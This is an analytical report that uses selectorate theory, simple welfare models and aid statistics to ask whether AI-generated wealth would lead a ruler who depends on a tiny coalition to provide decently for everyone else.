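# Whether AI Abundance Would Make Life Under Small-Coalition Rule Tolerable

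## What the question is and the terms it needs

Advanced AI could one day make a ruler enormously rich and dependent on only a handful of people. This report asks whether everyone else in the country would live well enough under such a ruler. The answer helps determine how bad it would be if AI concentrated power in very few hands.

One hopeful answer is that AI might produce so much that most people would live in better conditions than the very richest do today. They would have no political power, but they could be well-off if the powerful allowed it. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, lists this among the counterarguments to the concern it raises. 80,000 Hours does not find the argument compelling, but thinks it plausible enough to weigh.

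Selectorate theory, a political science theory of how leaders stay in office, suggests a gloomier answer, that rulers spend on the people who keep them in power, however much they could afford to spend on everybody else. A related view is that rulers look after people whose labour they need or whose anger they fear, so a ruler with machines for workers and soldiers would have little reason to look after anybody. People who hold these views easily misunderstand one another, because "supporters", "welfare" and "tolerable" can each mean several things.

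### Who keeps a ruler in power

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith built selectorate theory on the assumption that leaders want above all to stay in office. They compare countries by the sizes of two groups rather than by categories such as democracy and monarchy.

The selectorate is everyone who has some formal or practical say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power. In a company, the selectorate is the shareholders, who vote on who runs it, and the winning coalition is the holders of just enough shares to carry the vote. If one family owns 51 percent, that family is the winning coalition, and the chief executive can keep the job even if every other shareholder objects.

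*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives examples of selectorates and winning coalitions. When Richard I of England died in April 1199, 197 barons and the pope made up the whole selectorate, and they chose his successor from three candidates. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had universal adult suffrage and therefore a huge selectorate on paper, but his hold on power rested on the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen. Bill Clinton won the US presidency in 1992 with about 43 percent of the vote, but his winning coalition was arguably smaller, since he needed only slightly more than George Bush's 38 percent.

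Scholars count the selectorate of a one-party state in different ways. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) list the party's members as the selectorate and its central committee as the winning coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues put nearly every Soviet citizen in the selectorate, reasoning that almost anyone had some chance, however small, of rising to prominence. The choice matters in the theory because a large selectorate gives the ruler many possible replacements for any disloyal supporter. It matters less for how ordinary people fare under a rich ruler, since on either count only a few people's support was essential.

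Small-coalition rule is government in which the winning coalition is a tiny share of the population. It overlaps with dictatorship but is not quite the same. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compared their index of coalition size with an index of democracy and found a correlation of 0.9995 among the most democratic and most autocratic countries, but only 0.63 among the countries in between. Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew, from 1965 to 1990, scored 0.75 for coalition size and 0.40 for democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say their index may exaggerate how broadly based Lee's government was, or it may capture real popular support that the democracy index misses. Which explanation is right affects whether Singapore, often cited as an autocracy that governed well, is evidence about small-coalition rule.

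### What a ruler can hand out

Private goods are benefits that go only to chosen people, such as money, contracts or a town hall job for the mayor's nephew. Public goods are benefits that reach everyone, including coalition members, such as street lighting, clean air and safety from invasion.

Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare apply economists' two tests for a public good to selectorate theory. The good must be nonexcludable, meaning that nobody can keep a particular person from enjoying it, and nonrival, meaning that one person's enjoyment leaves as much for others. The slides give national defence, free speech and public parks as examples, though a park stops qualifying if it is gated.

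Most of what people call welfare fails the first test, because providers can withhold it from particular people. A clinic can turn a patient away, a ministry can stop one family's stipend and go on paying the neighbours, and a housing office can give the flat to somebody else. When benefits like these go to people outside the winning coalition, they are transfers to outsiders. A ruler might hand them out from kindness, or to weaken popular support for opponents, a practice called mass co-optation.

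Selectorate theorists have blurred the line between public and private goods. Their 2001 article listed public health, education and other social services as public goods, alongside national security, property rights and the rule of law. This is partly justified, because a vaccination campaign also protects unvaccinated people, and widespread literacy helps employers who paid for nobody's schooling. But vaccinations and school places are excludable, and whoever controls the list of recipients decides who gets them. It is safer to split such programmes and count as public goods only the benefits that reach people whether or not they are on a list.

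Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, accept that all real policies mix the two kinds. Their example comes from the political scientist Robert Bates, who described how many African governments used farm policy to reward supporters. State marketing boards bought all crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price. To keep farmers producing, governments offered cheap loans, fertiliser, seed and irrigation. A higher price would have helped everyone who sold a crop, but subsidies let governments favour some farmers over others. A policy that seemed to help agriculture in general was therefore partly a way to reward supporters.

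The distinction between public goods and transfers matters because the theory's formal model does not include transfers to outsiders. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2008), the ruler can spend revenue on public goods, spend it on private goods for the coalition, or keep it. People outside the coalition benefit only from public goods. The model therefore does not describe an autocrat who pays every citizen a stipend. Such a stipend could mean that the theory is wrong or only incomplete, and classifying it as a public good would not show which.

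Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that selectorate theory's link between broad coalitions and public goods depends on a few modelling choices that its core assumptions do not justify. They find that without those choices, leaders of more inclusive regimes will not necessarily rely on public goods, though they may be more likely to provide club goods. A club good is something that members share and outsiders cannot use, such as a members-only swimming pool. If Arena and Nicoletti are right, sorting all spending into private and public is too coarse for democracies as well as for dictatorships.

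### Where the money comes from, and why AI matters

The surplus is the revenue left to the ruler after paying what staying in power requires. In the event transcript *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (Harvard Growth Lab, 2022), Bueno de Mesquita explained that leaders might spend it on pet projects or civic-minded ones, or put it in a Swiss bank account. The theory leaves that choice to the leader, which is an important gap when a ruler has far more money than staying in power costs.

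Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also separate state revenue by source. Taxes on wages and trade come in only if people work. Free resources are revenue that hardly depends on citizens' work, such as oil income and foreign aid. A state that lives mainly on free resources is a rentier state. AI abundance means output many times larger than today's, with AI and robots producing most of it. A government that owned or taxed that output would have more free resources than any oil state has had.

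AI raises the question now because it could remove two reasons governments have had to care about large numbers of people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, rather than on their citizens' labour, would have little incentive to ensure citizens have a voice. Rulers might also need fewer helpers. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that a project of that size staffed by AI would not require winning over so many people.

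The amount of work AI does in late 2026 varies widely. At the American company Anthropic, the AI model Claude now writes 90 percent of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). AI use is far less common in the wider workforce. For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults over the summer and found that 55 percent of workers do not use AI regularly.

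No ruler yet has the wealth assumed in this question. An imaginary country of 10 million people illustrates the scale. Its government takes in $100 billion a year, or $10,000 per resident. AI then raises that revenue a hundredfold, to $10 trillion a year, or $1 million per resident. 80,000 Hours puts the combined fortunes of the three richest men alive at around $1 trillion. The country's ruler would receive ten times that every year and would still depend on a tiny winning coalition.

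The example simplifies by assuming that the population stays the same, the new revenue does not depend on anybody's work, and a dollar buys what it buys today. The assumption about prices is the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible economy in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities become harder to afford even as total output grows. In such an economy, $1 million per head would buy much less than it does today. The 10 million also include everyone who lives in the country, including foreign workers, prisoners and people the ruler dislikes. These groups could be much worse off than the average suggests.

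### What "tolerable" could mean

Two people can agree on every fact about such a country and still disagree about whether life there is tolerable, because they hold it to different standards.

By the material standard, life is tolerable if people have a good level of food, housing, medical care and other things that money buys. "Good" could mean anything from a decent life by present standards to the extraordinary comfort that 80,000 Hours mentions. Any comparison with real countries requires choosing a level first, and a low one makes the optimist's case much easier to defend.

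The security standard also requires that people can rely on keeping what they have. Take a resident of the example country who receives $50,000 a year and a free flat, both of which an official can cancel with a text message. She does well by the material standard but badly by the security standard. If she criticises the ruler, the ruler can easily take away her flat, which is a transfer, but cannot take away her clean air, which is a public good, without also taking it from her neighbours. Everyone could lose their transfers at once if the ruler, or a successor, lost interest in paying. 80,000 Hours argues that leaders whose power was secure would be strongly tempted to backtrack whenever other people's interests became inconvenient, and would face no repercussions.

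The freedom standard requires that people have liberty and some say over their own lives. It covers personal freedom, such as choosing where to live, what to publish and whom to meet, and political freedom, which is having a part in the decisions that govern everyone. Someone could care a lot about personal freedom and very little about voting. 80,000 Hours notes that on some philosophical views, political power is valuable in itself, regardless of any income or safety it brings.

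Each standard requires different evidence. Income, housing and health figures from a single good year can show whether a country meets the material standard. Judging security takes decades, because the tests come when revenue falls, a new ruler takes over or a recipient causes trouble. Judging freedom requires looking at what people may do and decide, and someone who insists on freedom could accept every hopeful claim about the ruler's generosity and still find life under that rule intolerable.

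## The case that a very rich ruler could afford to be generous

The hopeful view is mainly about material living standards. People who hold it need not believe that the ruler would be kind or could be forced to share. They argue that once output is large enough, a good life for everyone would cost so little that a ruler with a trace of goodwill would pay for it. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a cautious version in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He writes that perhaps a tiny amount of redistribution and some private charity would let even the poor "live like kings", though he links to a strong objection in the same sentence. Zvi Mowshowitz is surer in *Dos Capital*. He thinks a very small tax could keep everyone now alive in material wealth beyond present imagining, if people still controlled the economy, which he doubts and assumes only for the sake of argument.

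### What it would cost

In the imaginary country of 10 million people, paying everyone $20,000 a year would cost $200 billion, twice the government's revenue before AI. Once AI has raised revenue to $10 trillion, the same payments would take 2 percent of it. The ruler must first pay to stay in power, but even if 1,000 essential supporters each received $1 billion a year, $9 trillion would remain, and the payments to everyone else would take 2.2 percent of that.

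Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses International Monetary Fund projections, puts world output this year at $123.6 trillion. Paying each of the world's about 8.3 billion people $20,000 a year would cost $166 trillion, a third more than the world produces. If output rose a hundredfold, the payments would cost 1.3 percent of it. A ruler whose revenue was only a quarter of that larger output could make them with a little over 5 percent of that revenue.

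In a similar calculation in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) imagine an economy so large that 5 percent of it would give every person $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment. They start from a population of 7.6 billion and a 2017 world output of $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. Output would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, which is about six doublings.

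With this year's output and population, the factor at market exchange rates falls from 75 to about 54, partly because inflation has reduced what $40,000 buys since 2017. Over the past century, output per person doubled about every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite, argues that after human-level machine intelligence the economy could double every year or even every month.

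Bostrom and colleagues give two further reasons why the case for a guaranteed income would be stronger with AI abundance than it is now. A payment today would be far less generous yet take a larger share of output. It might also lead many people to stop working, a worry that mostly disappears if machines do the work. As evidence that people might give up 5 percent, they note that the ten richest Americans were giving away twice that on average.

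### How much goodwill it would take

Bostrom and colleagues argue that a poor state would change few lives by giving 0.1 percent of its output to foreigners, while an extremely rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent life with the same share. Whether the rich state gave 0.1, 1 or 10 percent might then matter much less than whether it gave anything. They call the willingness to give a minute share epsilon-magnanimity, after the letter mathematicians use for very small quantities.

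They illustrate it with a planner who cares mostly about shoppers' wish for cheap meat and slightly about animals. The planner allows factory farming while the country is poor. As the country grows richer, cheap meat matters less and less to the shoppers, and eventually the planner outlaws the farms. A planner who cared nothing for animals would never do so, however rich the country became.

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong applied the same reasoning to whoever ends up controlling AI. In the discussion under *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, the commenter argued that AI will bring unimaginable wealth, that people who are at least slightly altruistic will probably end up holding a considerable part of it, and that they would rather give up a little than watch the largest humanitarian catastrophe in history. The commenter added that the sacrifice might be as small as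 "one one-millionth of someone's wealth".

That figure is too small for the example country. A millionth of $10 trillion is $10 million, or one dollar per resident. Paying each resident $20,000 out of a millionth of revenue would require revenue to grow two-millionfold, rather than a hundredfold. So "a tiny bit of altruism is enough" is true only above some level of wealth, and after hundredfold growth the ruler would need to be 20,000 times more altruistic than the commenter supposed.

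A simple model shows how the ruler's preferences and wealth combine. Suppose the ruler splits the revenue between personal uses and transfers to outsiders, and chooses the split that maximises

(1 − a) ln(own use) + a ln(transfers)

Here "a" is the weight the ruler puts on outsiders, between 0 and 1, and "ln" is the natural logarithm. With a logarithm, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, so one more dollar matters less as the total grows. The ruler does best when the last dollar of own use adds as much satisfaction as the last dollar of transfers, which happens when (1 − a) / own use = a / transfers. Since the two amounts add up to the revenue, transfers always equal a times the revenue. A ruler whose a stays at 2 percent pays each resident $200 a year before AI and $20,000 after it.

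The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that the ruler tires of personal spending and of giving at the same rate. The table compares four rulers who each give 2 percent of revenue, or $200 per resident, when revenue is $100 billion. They differ only in how quickly they tire of extra personal spending.

| When the ruler's own spending doubles, the value of one more dollar of it | Share given when revenue is $10 trillion | Payment per resident |
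|---|---|---|
| falls by three quarters | 51% | $507,000 |
| halves (the model above) | 2% | $20,000 |
| falls by 29 percent | 0.2% | $2,000 |
| stays the same | 0.02% | $200 |

The first ruler's wants can almost be satisfied. Someone who wants palaces, good food and the best doctors eventually runs out of things to buy, which leaves most of any further revenue available for other people. The last ruler has a use for every dollar, so residents gain nothing even if revenue rises a hundredfold.

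Which of these rulers is realistic depends on what people with great power want. The desire for personal comfort can be satisfied, but the desire for status is harder to satisfy because it depends on having more than a rival. Military spending can grow without limit if a neighbouring ruler is also a hundred times richer and buying robots. Expansion has almost no limit. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that a civilisation with advanced space probes could reach 10^18 to 10^20 stars, and a ruler who wants to settle them could see every dollar spent at home as a loss.

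Another LessWrong commenter thought satiation would also make politics calmer, because seizing power becomes less appealing as people get closer to satisfying their selfish wants. The commenter cited Norway, which became rich from oil without becoming noticeably more authoritarian. Even if oil grew to 95 percent of the economy, the commenter expected the poorest tenth of Norwegians to live better than the richest tenth of any major Western country today. When someone objected that other oil producers had fared much worse, the commenter replied that they meant only countries that were already rich democracies, and conceded that this left a single case. Norway's voters could remove a government that kept the money, so the example is weak evidence of how a ruler who answers to a handful of people would behave.

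A second reply in the thread was that factions fight over survival and identity as well as wealth. If one group believes another will destroy it after taking power, no amount of money makes it safe for the first group to stand aside.

The argument fails for two kinds of ruler, however rich they are. One puts no weight on outsiders (a = 0). The other wants particular people to be poor, humiliated or gone. Bostrom and colleagues restrict their argument to aims that have a little support and that nobody opposes except because of the cost. A ruler who hates a minority would not start feeding it just because doing so cost almost nothing.

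### One ruler or many, and how secure

The small-altruism argument works better with many powerful people than with one. Bostrom and colleagues say a future could be minimally generous either because many actors with different values shape it or because one extremely powerful actor happens to be generous. If one powerful person in five would give nothing, the chance that outsiders get nothing is 20 percent under a single ruler and about one in ten million under ten independent rulers.

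But people also have to be able to reach a generous ruler. When the LessWrong commenter suggested that altruists might set up sanctuaries for everyone else, a critic asked why the poor would all end up there and not under someone less altruistic. If all ten rulers close their borders, on average a fifth of the population still gets nothing.

Alexander describes a future in which rulers would have a selfish reason to be generous. He imagines each of today's roughly 3,000 billionaires as the immortal "god-king" of a different colony world, competing with the others for subjects, probably by offering better material conditions. Such competition could raise living standards, but only if people can leave, other rulers will take them in, and rulers want subjects at all, which they might not if machines do the work. Alexander calls these stories weird and unprovable science fiction.

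How kind a single ruler is likely to be depends partly on how that person got power. 80,000 Hours considers whether the route to power might favor unusually competent people, or people who took charge reluctantly because others were racing to build unsafe AI. It thinks this is possible but perhaps not likely, and says elsewhere in the same profile that people willing to seize power will quite likely have other bad traits.

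The profile also offers an argument about repression, which bears on the security and freedom standards. Autocrats censor and torture partly to protect their position. If power became so concentrated that leaders could never lose it, they would no longer have a rational reason to restrict speech or torture dissidents and might leave people alone, though spite or fanaticism could still drive them to repression.

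The argument is weakest where it relies on the ruler being guaranteed to stay in power. Even a ruler who is 99 percent sure of this gains something from silencing critics, and the AI that might make a ruler feel safe would also make silencing them easier. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the wider elite or the public, take a larger share of national output and control citizens' behaviour in finer detail. The same guarantee would also protect a ruler who stopped paying the stipends.

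One commenter in a later copy of the LessWrong discussion found all four steps of the small-altruism argument plausible, but thought it more likely that Earth would become "a nature reserve for humans" while the few took the stars. The commenter also worried that the contest for power would eliminate some kinds of altruists early on, including those unwilling to copy their rivals' methods.

### What AI company leaders have promised

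The people who run AI companies could plausibly come to control AI wealth, so their promises are some evidence of how generous whoever controls it might be. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that enormous total wealth might make it feasible to keep paying employees long after they stop providing economic value in the traditional sense (Fortune, 2026). He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026). In a June essay covered by Fortune (2026), he wrote that the key challenge would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits".

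In April 2026 OpenAI called for a public wealth fund, taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labour, and a four-day working week, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, long favoured a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, but now prefers to give people access to AI's productive power. Fortune reported in June that he had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a public stake in AI companies. Elon Musk wants the US government to send out "universal HIGH INCOME" cheques, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that something similar may be necessary.

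Most of these statements commit the speaker to nothing. Musk's cheques would come from the federal government. OpenAI's fund and taxes would need new laws, which OpenAI cannot pass. Weeks, a critic of the proposals, similarly argues that true redistribution takes public legislation and progressive taxation. The Anthropic founders' pledge does concern their own money, but it promises gifts to philanthropy, not an income that any particular person could claim. A campaigner who has worked full-time on basic income since 2013 wrote for the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026) that he had watched the idea go from seeming crazy to seeming inevitable among people building AI, and had watched that shift "accomplish very little".

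An earlier structure bound OpenAI more tightly. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and all further profit went to a nonprofit. Alexander thought the plan had plausibly been to pay that further profit out to the public, given Altman's interest in basic income. In late 2024 the company announced that it would become a for-profit business with a nonprofit attached, whose work would include charity in health care, education and science. One investor said there was a lot of talk about removing the cap. OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025. The cap had been a written commitment by a company with an unusual sense of public duty, and it came under pressure before there was any extreme profit to share.

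A firmer version would be a contract signed in advance. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI firms commit now to donating a significant part of any profits so large that only transformative AI breakthroughs could produce them. Signing early is cheap, since few firms expect such profits. It is also sensible for the firms, because Bostrom and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows who will win and that most people would gain from an insurance-like scheme that shared the winnings. The eventual winner would no longer need that insurance, so the reason to sign is stronger before anyone has won.

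A contract would then have to bind a winner who regretted signing it. Independent courts could enforce it, but a ruler who appoints the judges could ignore it.

The promises are also limited as evidence because billionaires are making them while voters can still tax the rich and governments can still regulate them. Axios describes the billionaires behind these proposals as keenly aware that the politics of extreme wealth could turn dangerous fast. Mowshowitz argues that once people without capital have no leverage, whatever they receive is charity. He still expects most groups in control to redistribute some wealth while keeping power.

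### The poverty that nobody has paid to end

Critics of the hopeful view can point out that extreme poverty persists even though nearly ending it would cost relatively little. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reducing the share of people in extreme poverty to 1 percent would cost $304 billion a year, or 0.28 percent of world output. The paper defines extreme poverty as living on less than $2.15 a day, adjusted for local prices in 2017. The estimate assumes cash payments based on things officials can check, such as what a house is made of. It uses household surveys from 34 countries that hold 76 percent of the world's poor and extends the result to other countries.

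If officials knew exactly how poor everyone was and gave each poor person just enough to reach the poverty line, the cost would be only 0.08 percent of world output. But surveys typically cover between one person in 10,000 and one in 100,000, so officials must rely on imperfect information. Some payments go to people who are not poor, and some poor people are missed. In the 34 countries, this made the programme four times as expensive as it would be with perfect information. The average cost was 16 percent of national output, which these countries could not easily pay, and most would need money from abroad.

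Foreign aid is smaller than that and shrinking. The main donor countries gave $174.3 billion in official aid in 2025, or 0.26 percent of their combined income, down from 0.34 percent a year earlier (OECD, 2026). Aid fell 23.1 percent in real terms, the largest drop on record, and the OECD expects it to fall another 5.8 percent in 2026. Ending extreme poverty would cost about 1.7 times the whole aid budget, and much aid goes elsewhere. Ukraine alone received $44.9 billion, counting money from European Union institutions, which was more than the donors gave directly to all the least developed countries.

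Foreign aid is a fair test of the small-altruism argument because poor foreigners are in roughly the same position with a donor government as outsiders are with an autocrat. They cannot vote it out, and it seldom needs their labour. Rich countries have known for decades that a small share of their income would transform these people's lives, but they have not given enough.

The hopeful side has a good reply, which is that donors already give something. If their incomes rose a hundredfold and they kept giving 0.26 percent, aid would come to about $17 trillion a year. If it all reached the people who live on less than $3 a day, just over 800 million by 80,000 Hours' count, each would get more than $20,000 a year. The $304 billion programme would then cost about 0.0025 percent of world output. The model above therefore predicts today's failure, because donors care a little but are not yet rich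 enough for a small share of their income to be enough.

A single ruler would also avoid two obstacles that donor countries face. Each donor can hope that the others will pay, but a sole ruler has no other donors to rely on. And a ruler who paid every resident would not have to guess who is poor.

The reply depends on the share given away staying the same as wealth grows, but in the latest aid figures, donors cut their share by about a quarter in one year. US aid fell by 56.9 percent, and the five largest donors accounted for 95.7 percent of the total decline. Eight of the 34 donor countries held their aid steady or increased it, which softened the fall a little. If a single ruler paid everyone's stipend, there would be no other donor to soften a cut.

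## What selectorate theory predicts as the ruler gets richer

Selectorate theory makes firm predictions only about what a ruler must spend to stay in power, whereas the hopeful argument starts from what a very rich ruler could afford. A ruler may be kind with whatever is left over, but the theory doesn't firmly predict it. Under the theory, whether AI abundance would help people outside the winning coalition depends on how fast the necessary spending grows with revenue and how much of it goes to things everyone can enjoy.

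### Why small coalitions get private goods

In their 2002 article, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain the basic trade-off with a ruler who has $1,000 to spend. Spending it all on a public good would give everyone a benefit worth $20. If the ruler needs 10 supporters, they would rather split the money for $100 each. If the ruler needs 100, splitting it gives them only $10 each, so they prefer the public good. The two options are equally attractive at 50 supporters.

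If the ruler is now a hundred times richer, and $100,000 buys a public good worth $2,000 to each person, ten supporters would still rather split the money, which comes to $10,000 each. The tipping point is still 50 supporters. Both options are worth more than before, but the ruler still chooses to pay the ten supporters.

In the full model the ruler can mix the two. R is the ruler's revenue, W is the number of people in the winning coalition and S is the number in the selectorate. Each coalition member gets private goods worth x dollars. Everyone in the country gets g units of public goods, which cost p dollars a unit. (The 2002 article uses the letters x and g the other way round.) The ruler therefore spends

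pg + Wx

and keeps the rest of R, which is the surplus.

Giving each of a ruler's W supporters one more dollar of private goods costs W dollars, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe coalition size as the implicit price of private goods. A ruler with ten supporters can give each of them a dollar for $10. A ruler with ten million would have to spend $10 million, and might please them more by spending it on cleaning up a river. The ruler chooses the mix that satisfies supporters at the lowest cost, so the mix shifts towards public goods as W grows.

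### Why supporters stay for less than a rival offers

The model is a repeated game. In each round, the ruler offers supporters a package, and a challenger tries to win over the coalition member who likes the ruler least, plus enough other people to form a new coalition. The challenger offers to spend all of R on them, while the ruler spends less than R, so the challenger's offer for that round is always better.

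The challenger cannot credibly promise to keep paying his supporters once he takes power. Rulers like and trust some people more than others, and in the model a new ruler learns whom he prefers only after taking office, then fills his coalition with those people. Someone who defected to him has the same chance of a lasting place as anyone else in the selectorate, which is W/S. With 1,000 places and five million candidates, that chance is one in 5,000.

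Some rulers have dropped the people who put them in power. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita report in *Political Life Cycles* (2026) that, of the 21 ministers in Fidel Castro's first cabinet after his victory in 1959, two were out by the end of the year and he replaced four more in 1960. Kim Jong Un ousted his uncle, who had helped bring him to power in North Korea, about a year after consolidating his rule.

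A supporter who stays loyal gets x and g in every round. A supporter who defects gets one very generous payout, then the usual public goods, and the usual private goods only with probability W/S. The ruler survives if supporters prefer to stay, which is when

satisfaction from x and g now + [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − W/S) × satisfaction from x ≥ satisfaction from the challenger's best offer

Here δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much supporters value the next round compared with this one. The middle term is the value of the future private goods that a defector would probably lose. It leaves out public goods because a defector would still enjoy them under the new ruler. This is the condition in the 2008 article by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith. The condition in the 2002 article can be rearranged into the same form, with a small extra term for how much a supporter personally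 likes the ruler.

The middle term makes up for part of the challenger's larger offer, so the ruler can keep supporters while giving them less than the challenger would. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this the loyalty norm. It is strongest when W is small and S is large, because a small coalition gets most of its rewards as private goods, which defectors risk losing, and a large selectorate makes defectors easy to replace. The theory therefore predicts that rulers prefer universal suffrage with rigged elections to an exclusive royal court. In *The Dictator's Handbook* (Carnegie Council, 2011), a talk named after his popular book with Bueno de Mesquita, Smith said that rigged elections help a ruler by reminding the people in office that they could be replaced.

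The theory also predicts that a ruler can keep supporters who care a lot about the future with smaller rewards, because they give more weight to the private goods they might lose. In this model, ordinary people also get less when the elite is patient. Rewards can fall over time as well. Melnick and colleagues assume that a ruler takes years to learn whom to trust. Supporters who have survived several reshuffles feel safer in their places and have more reason to defend the ruler, who can then give them less. Melnick and colleagues find in their data that total benefits, public goods and freedoms all decline the longer a leader stays in power, although these changes are small compared with the differences between large and small coalitions.

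### A worked illustration

The following numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for any country. Take the imaginary country of 10 million people again, and suppose that 5 million of them have a vote in rigged elections, so S = 5 million. The ruler needs 1,000 supporters. A unit of public goods costs $10,000, and supporters value next year 90 percent as much as this year, so δ = 0.9. Each supporter's satisfaction is

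√x + √g

which means that supporters need four times as much of either good to be twice as satisfied with it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the same square roots to work out their own results.

With these preferences, public goods take a share W / (W + p) of what the ruler spends on staying in power. That is 1,000 out of 11,000, or about 9 percent. Solving the survival condition gives the fraction of revenue that the ruler must spend:

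[(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S − δ(1 − W/S) × W/(W + p))]²

For this ruler it comes to about 1.2 percent. Neither formula includes R, so both percentages stay the same however rich the ruler becomes.

The table compares this ruler with one who needs only 10 supporters, and with the leader of the same country after fair elections, who needs half of the 5 million voters.

| Winning coalition | Revenue | Share spent on staying in power | Private goods for each member | Public goods spending per resident | Surplus |
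|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 billion | 1.2% | $1.08 million | $11 | $98.8 billion |
| 1,000 | $10 trillion | 1.2% | $108 million | $1,080 | $9.88 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | 1.0% | $10 billion | $10 | $9.90 trillion |
| 2.5 million | $100 billion | 96.5% | $154 | $9,600 | $3.5 billion |
| 2.5 million | $10 trillion | 96.5% | $15,400 | $961,000 | $349 billion |

A ruler has to spend more when the selectorate is smaller. If only 2,000 people could ever join the coalition of 1,000, as might be true under a military junta, a defector would have an even chance of a place under the next ruler. The ruler would then have to spend 3.9 percent of revenue, and at the lower revenue each supporter would get $3.5 million a year instead of $1.08 million.

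### What a hundredfold rise in revenue would change

Outsiders benefit when the ruler gets richer. Spending on public goods rises from $11 to $1,080 a head, because the challenger also has a hundred times more to offer and the ruler has to match the offer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same conclusion without assuming square roots. In their model, both spending on supporters and the welfare of people outside the coalition always rise with revenue. The theory therefore does not predict that AI abundance would do nothing for ordinary people.

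But at either level of wealth, the ruler with 1,000 supporters spends only about a tenth of a percent of revenue on public goods, which reach everyone. The fairly elected leader spends 96 percent. Even after the hundredfold rise, the ruler with 1,000 supporters spends about a ninth as much on public goods as the elected leader spent before it.

Spending per head is also a poor measure of how well people live. Residents share public goods, so each of them enjoys everything the ruler buys, which is about 10,800 units at the lower revenue. Taken literally, the model's square roots imply that each resident is then as satisfied as someone who receives $10,800 of private goods, and the figure rises to more than $1 million when revenue is $10 trillion. These figures are weak support for optimism because the model adds satisfaction from public goods to satisfaction from private goods, as though enough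 clean air and national defence could make up for having nothing to eat. Someone with no wage still needs food and a flat, which are excludable and therefore not among the model's public goods. The comparisons between rulers are more informative than the dollar amounts.

The fixed shares also come from the square roots. If supporters tired of yachts sooner than of clean air, a ruler who spent more on supporters would spend a larger share on clean air. A supporter who already receives $108 million a year might well care more about preventing pandemics than about another house. But very rich people can often buy private versions of public goods, such as filtered air and guarded compounds. The total needed to keep supporters loyal could also change, so it is hard to say whether outsiders would gain.

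### If the coalition shrinks too

If AI lets the ruler manage with 10 supporters instead of 1,000, spending on public goods falls back to $10 a head, cancelling the whole gain from hundredfold growth. When W is much smaller than p, public goods spending is roughly proportional to revenue multiplied by coalition size. A ruler who became a hundred times richer but cut the coalition only to 100 would spend about $101 a head, still nine times as much as before.

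Ten supporters is a small number, but Smith said in the Carnegie Council talk that people who tried to count the essential supporters in North Korea had argued over whether there were seven or eight. The number of people a real ruler depends on is disputed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call coalition size difficult to estimate, and Randall Holcombe, reviewing their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival* for the Independent Institute, noted problems in how they defined political variables.

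Rulers in the model always want a smaller coalition, because it costs less to keep loyal. Supporters have mixed feelings about shrinking it. In the illustration, yearly payments to the ten who stayed would rise from $108 million to $10 billion each, while the other 990 would lose everything. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that supporters who are unsure of their place will usually oppose a purge, so a ruler who wants one has to take them by surprise.

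Their example is Saddam Hussein, who took over the Iraqi presidency on 16 July 1979. Six days later he called the government's leading figures to a meeting, which he had filmed. He announced that he had discovered a plot, which most observers believe he invented, and read out the names of 68 supposed plotters one at a time. Guards escorted out those who were reluctant to leave, and the regime later executed 22 of the 68. The people still in the room cheered when they realised that he had spared them.

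Hussein still needed officers, engineers and policemen after the purge. A ruler who had machines for most of those jobs might still need a coalition larger than ten, because the people who maintain the machines or can switch them off might become essential supporters. AI could both raise revenue and reduce the number of essential supporters, and in the model, how outsiders fare depends on whether revenue grows faster than that number falls.

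### If public goods get cheaper

AI might also lower p, for instance by making flood defences cheaper to build or new diseases easier to detect. Suppose the price of a unit of public goods falls from $10,000 to $1,000. A ruler with 1,000 supporters and $10 trillion then splits the survival budget evenly between private and public goods. Spending on public goods rises from $1,080 to about $16,500 per resident, and each dollar buys ten times as much.

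Part of the increase occurs because supporters who get more of their rewards as public goods have less to lose by defecting. The ruler therefore has to spend more to keep them, 3.3 percent of revenue instead of 1.2 percent. Cheaper public goods thus weaken the loyalty norm as well as letting the same budget buy more.

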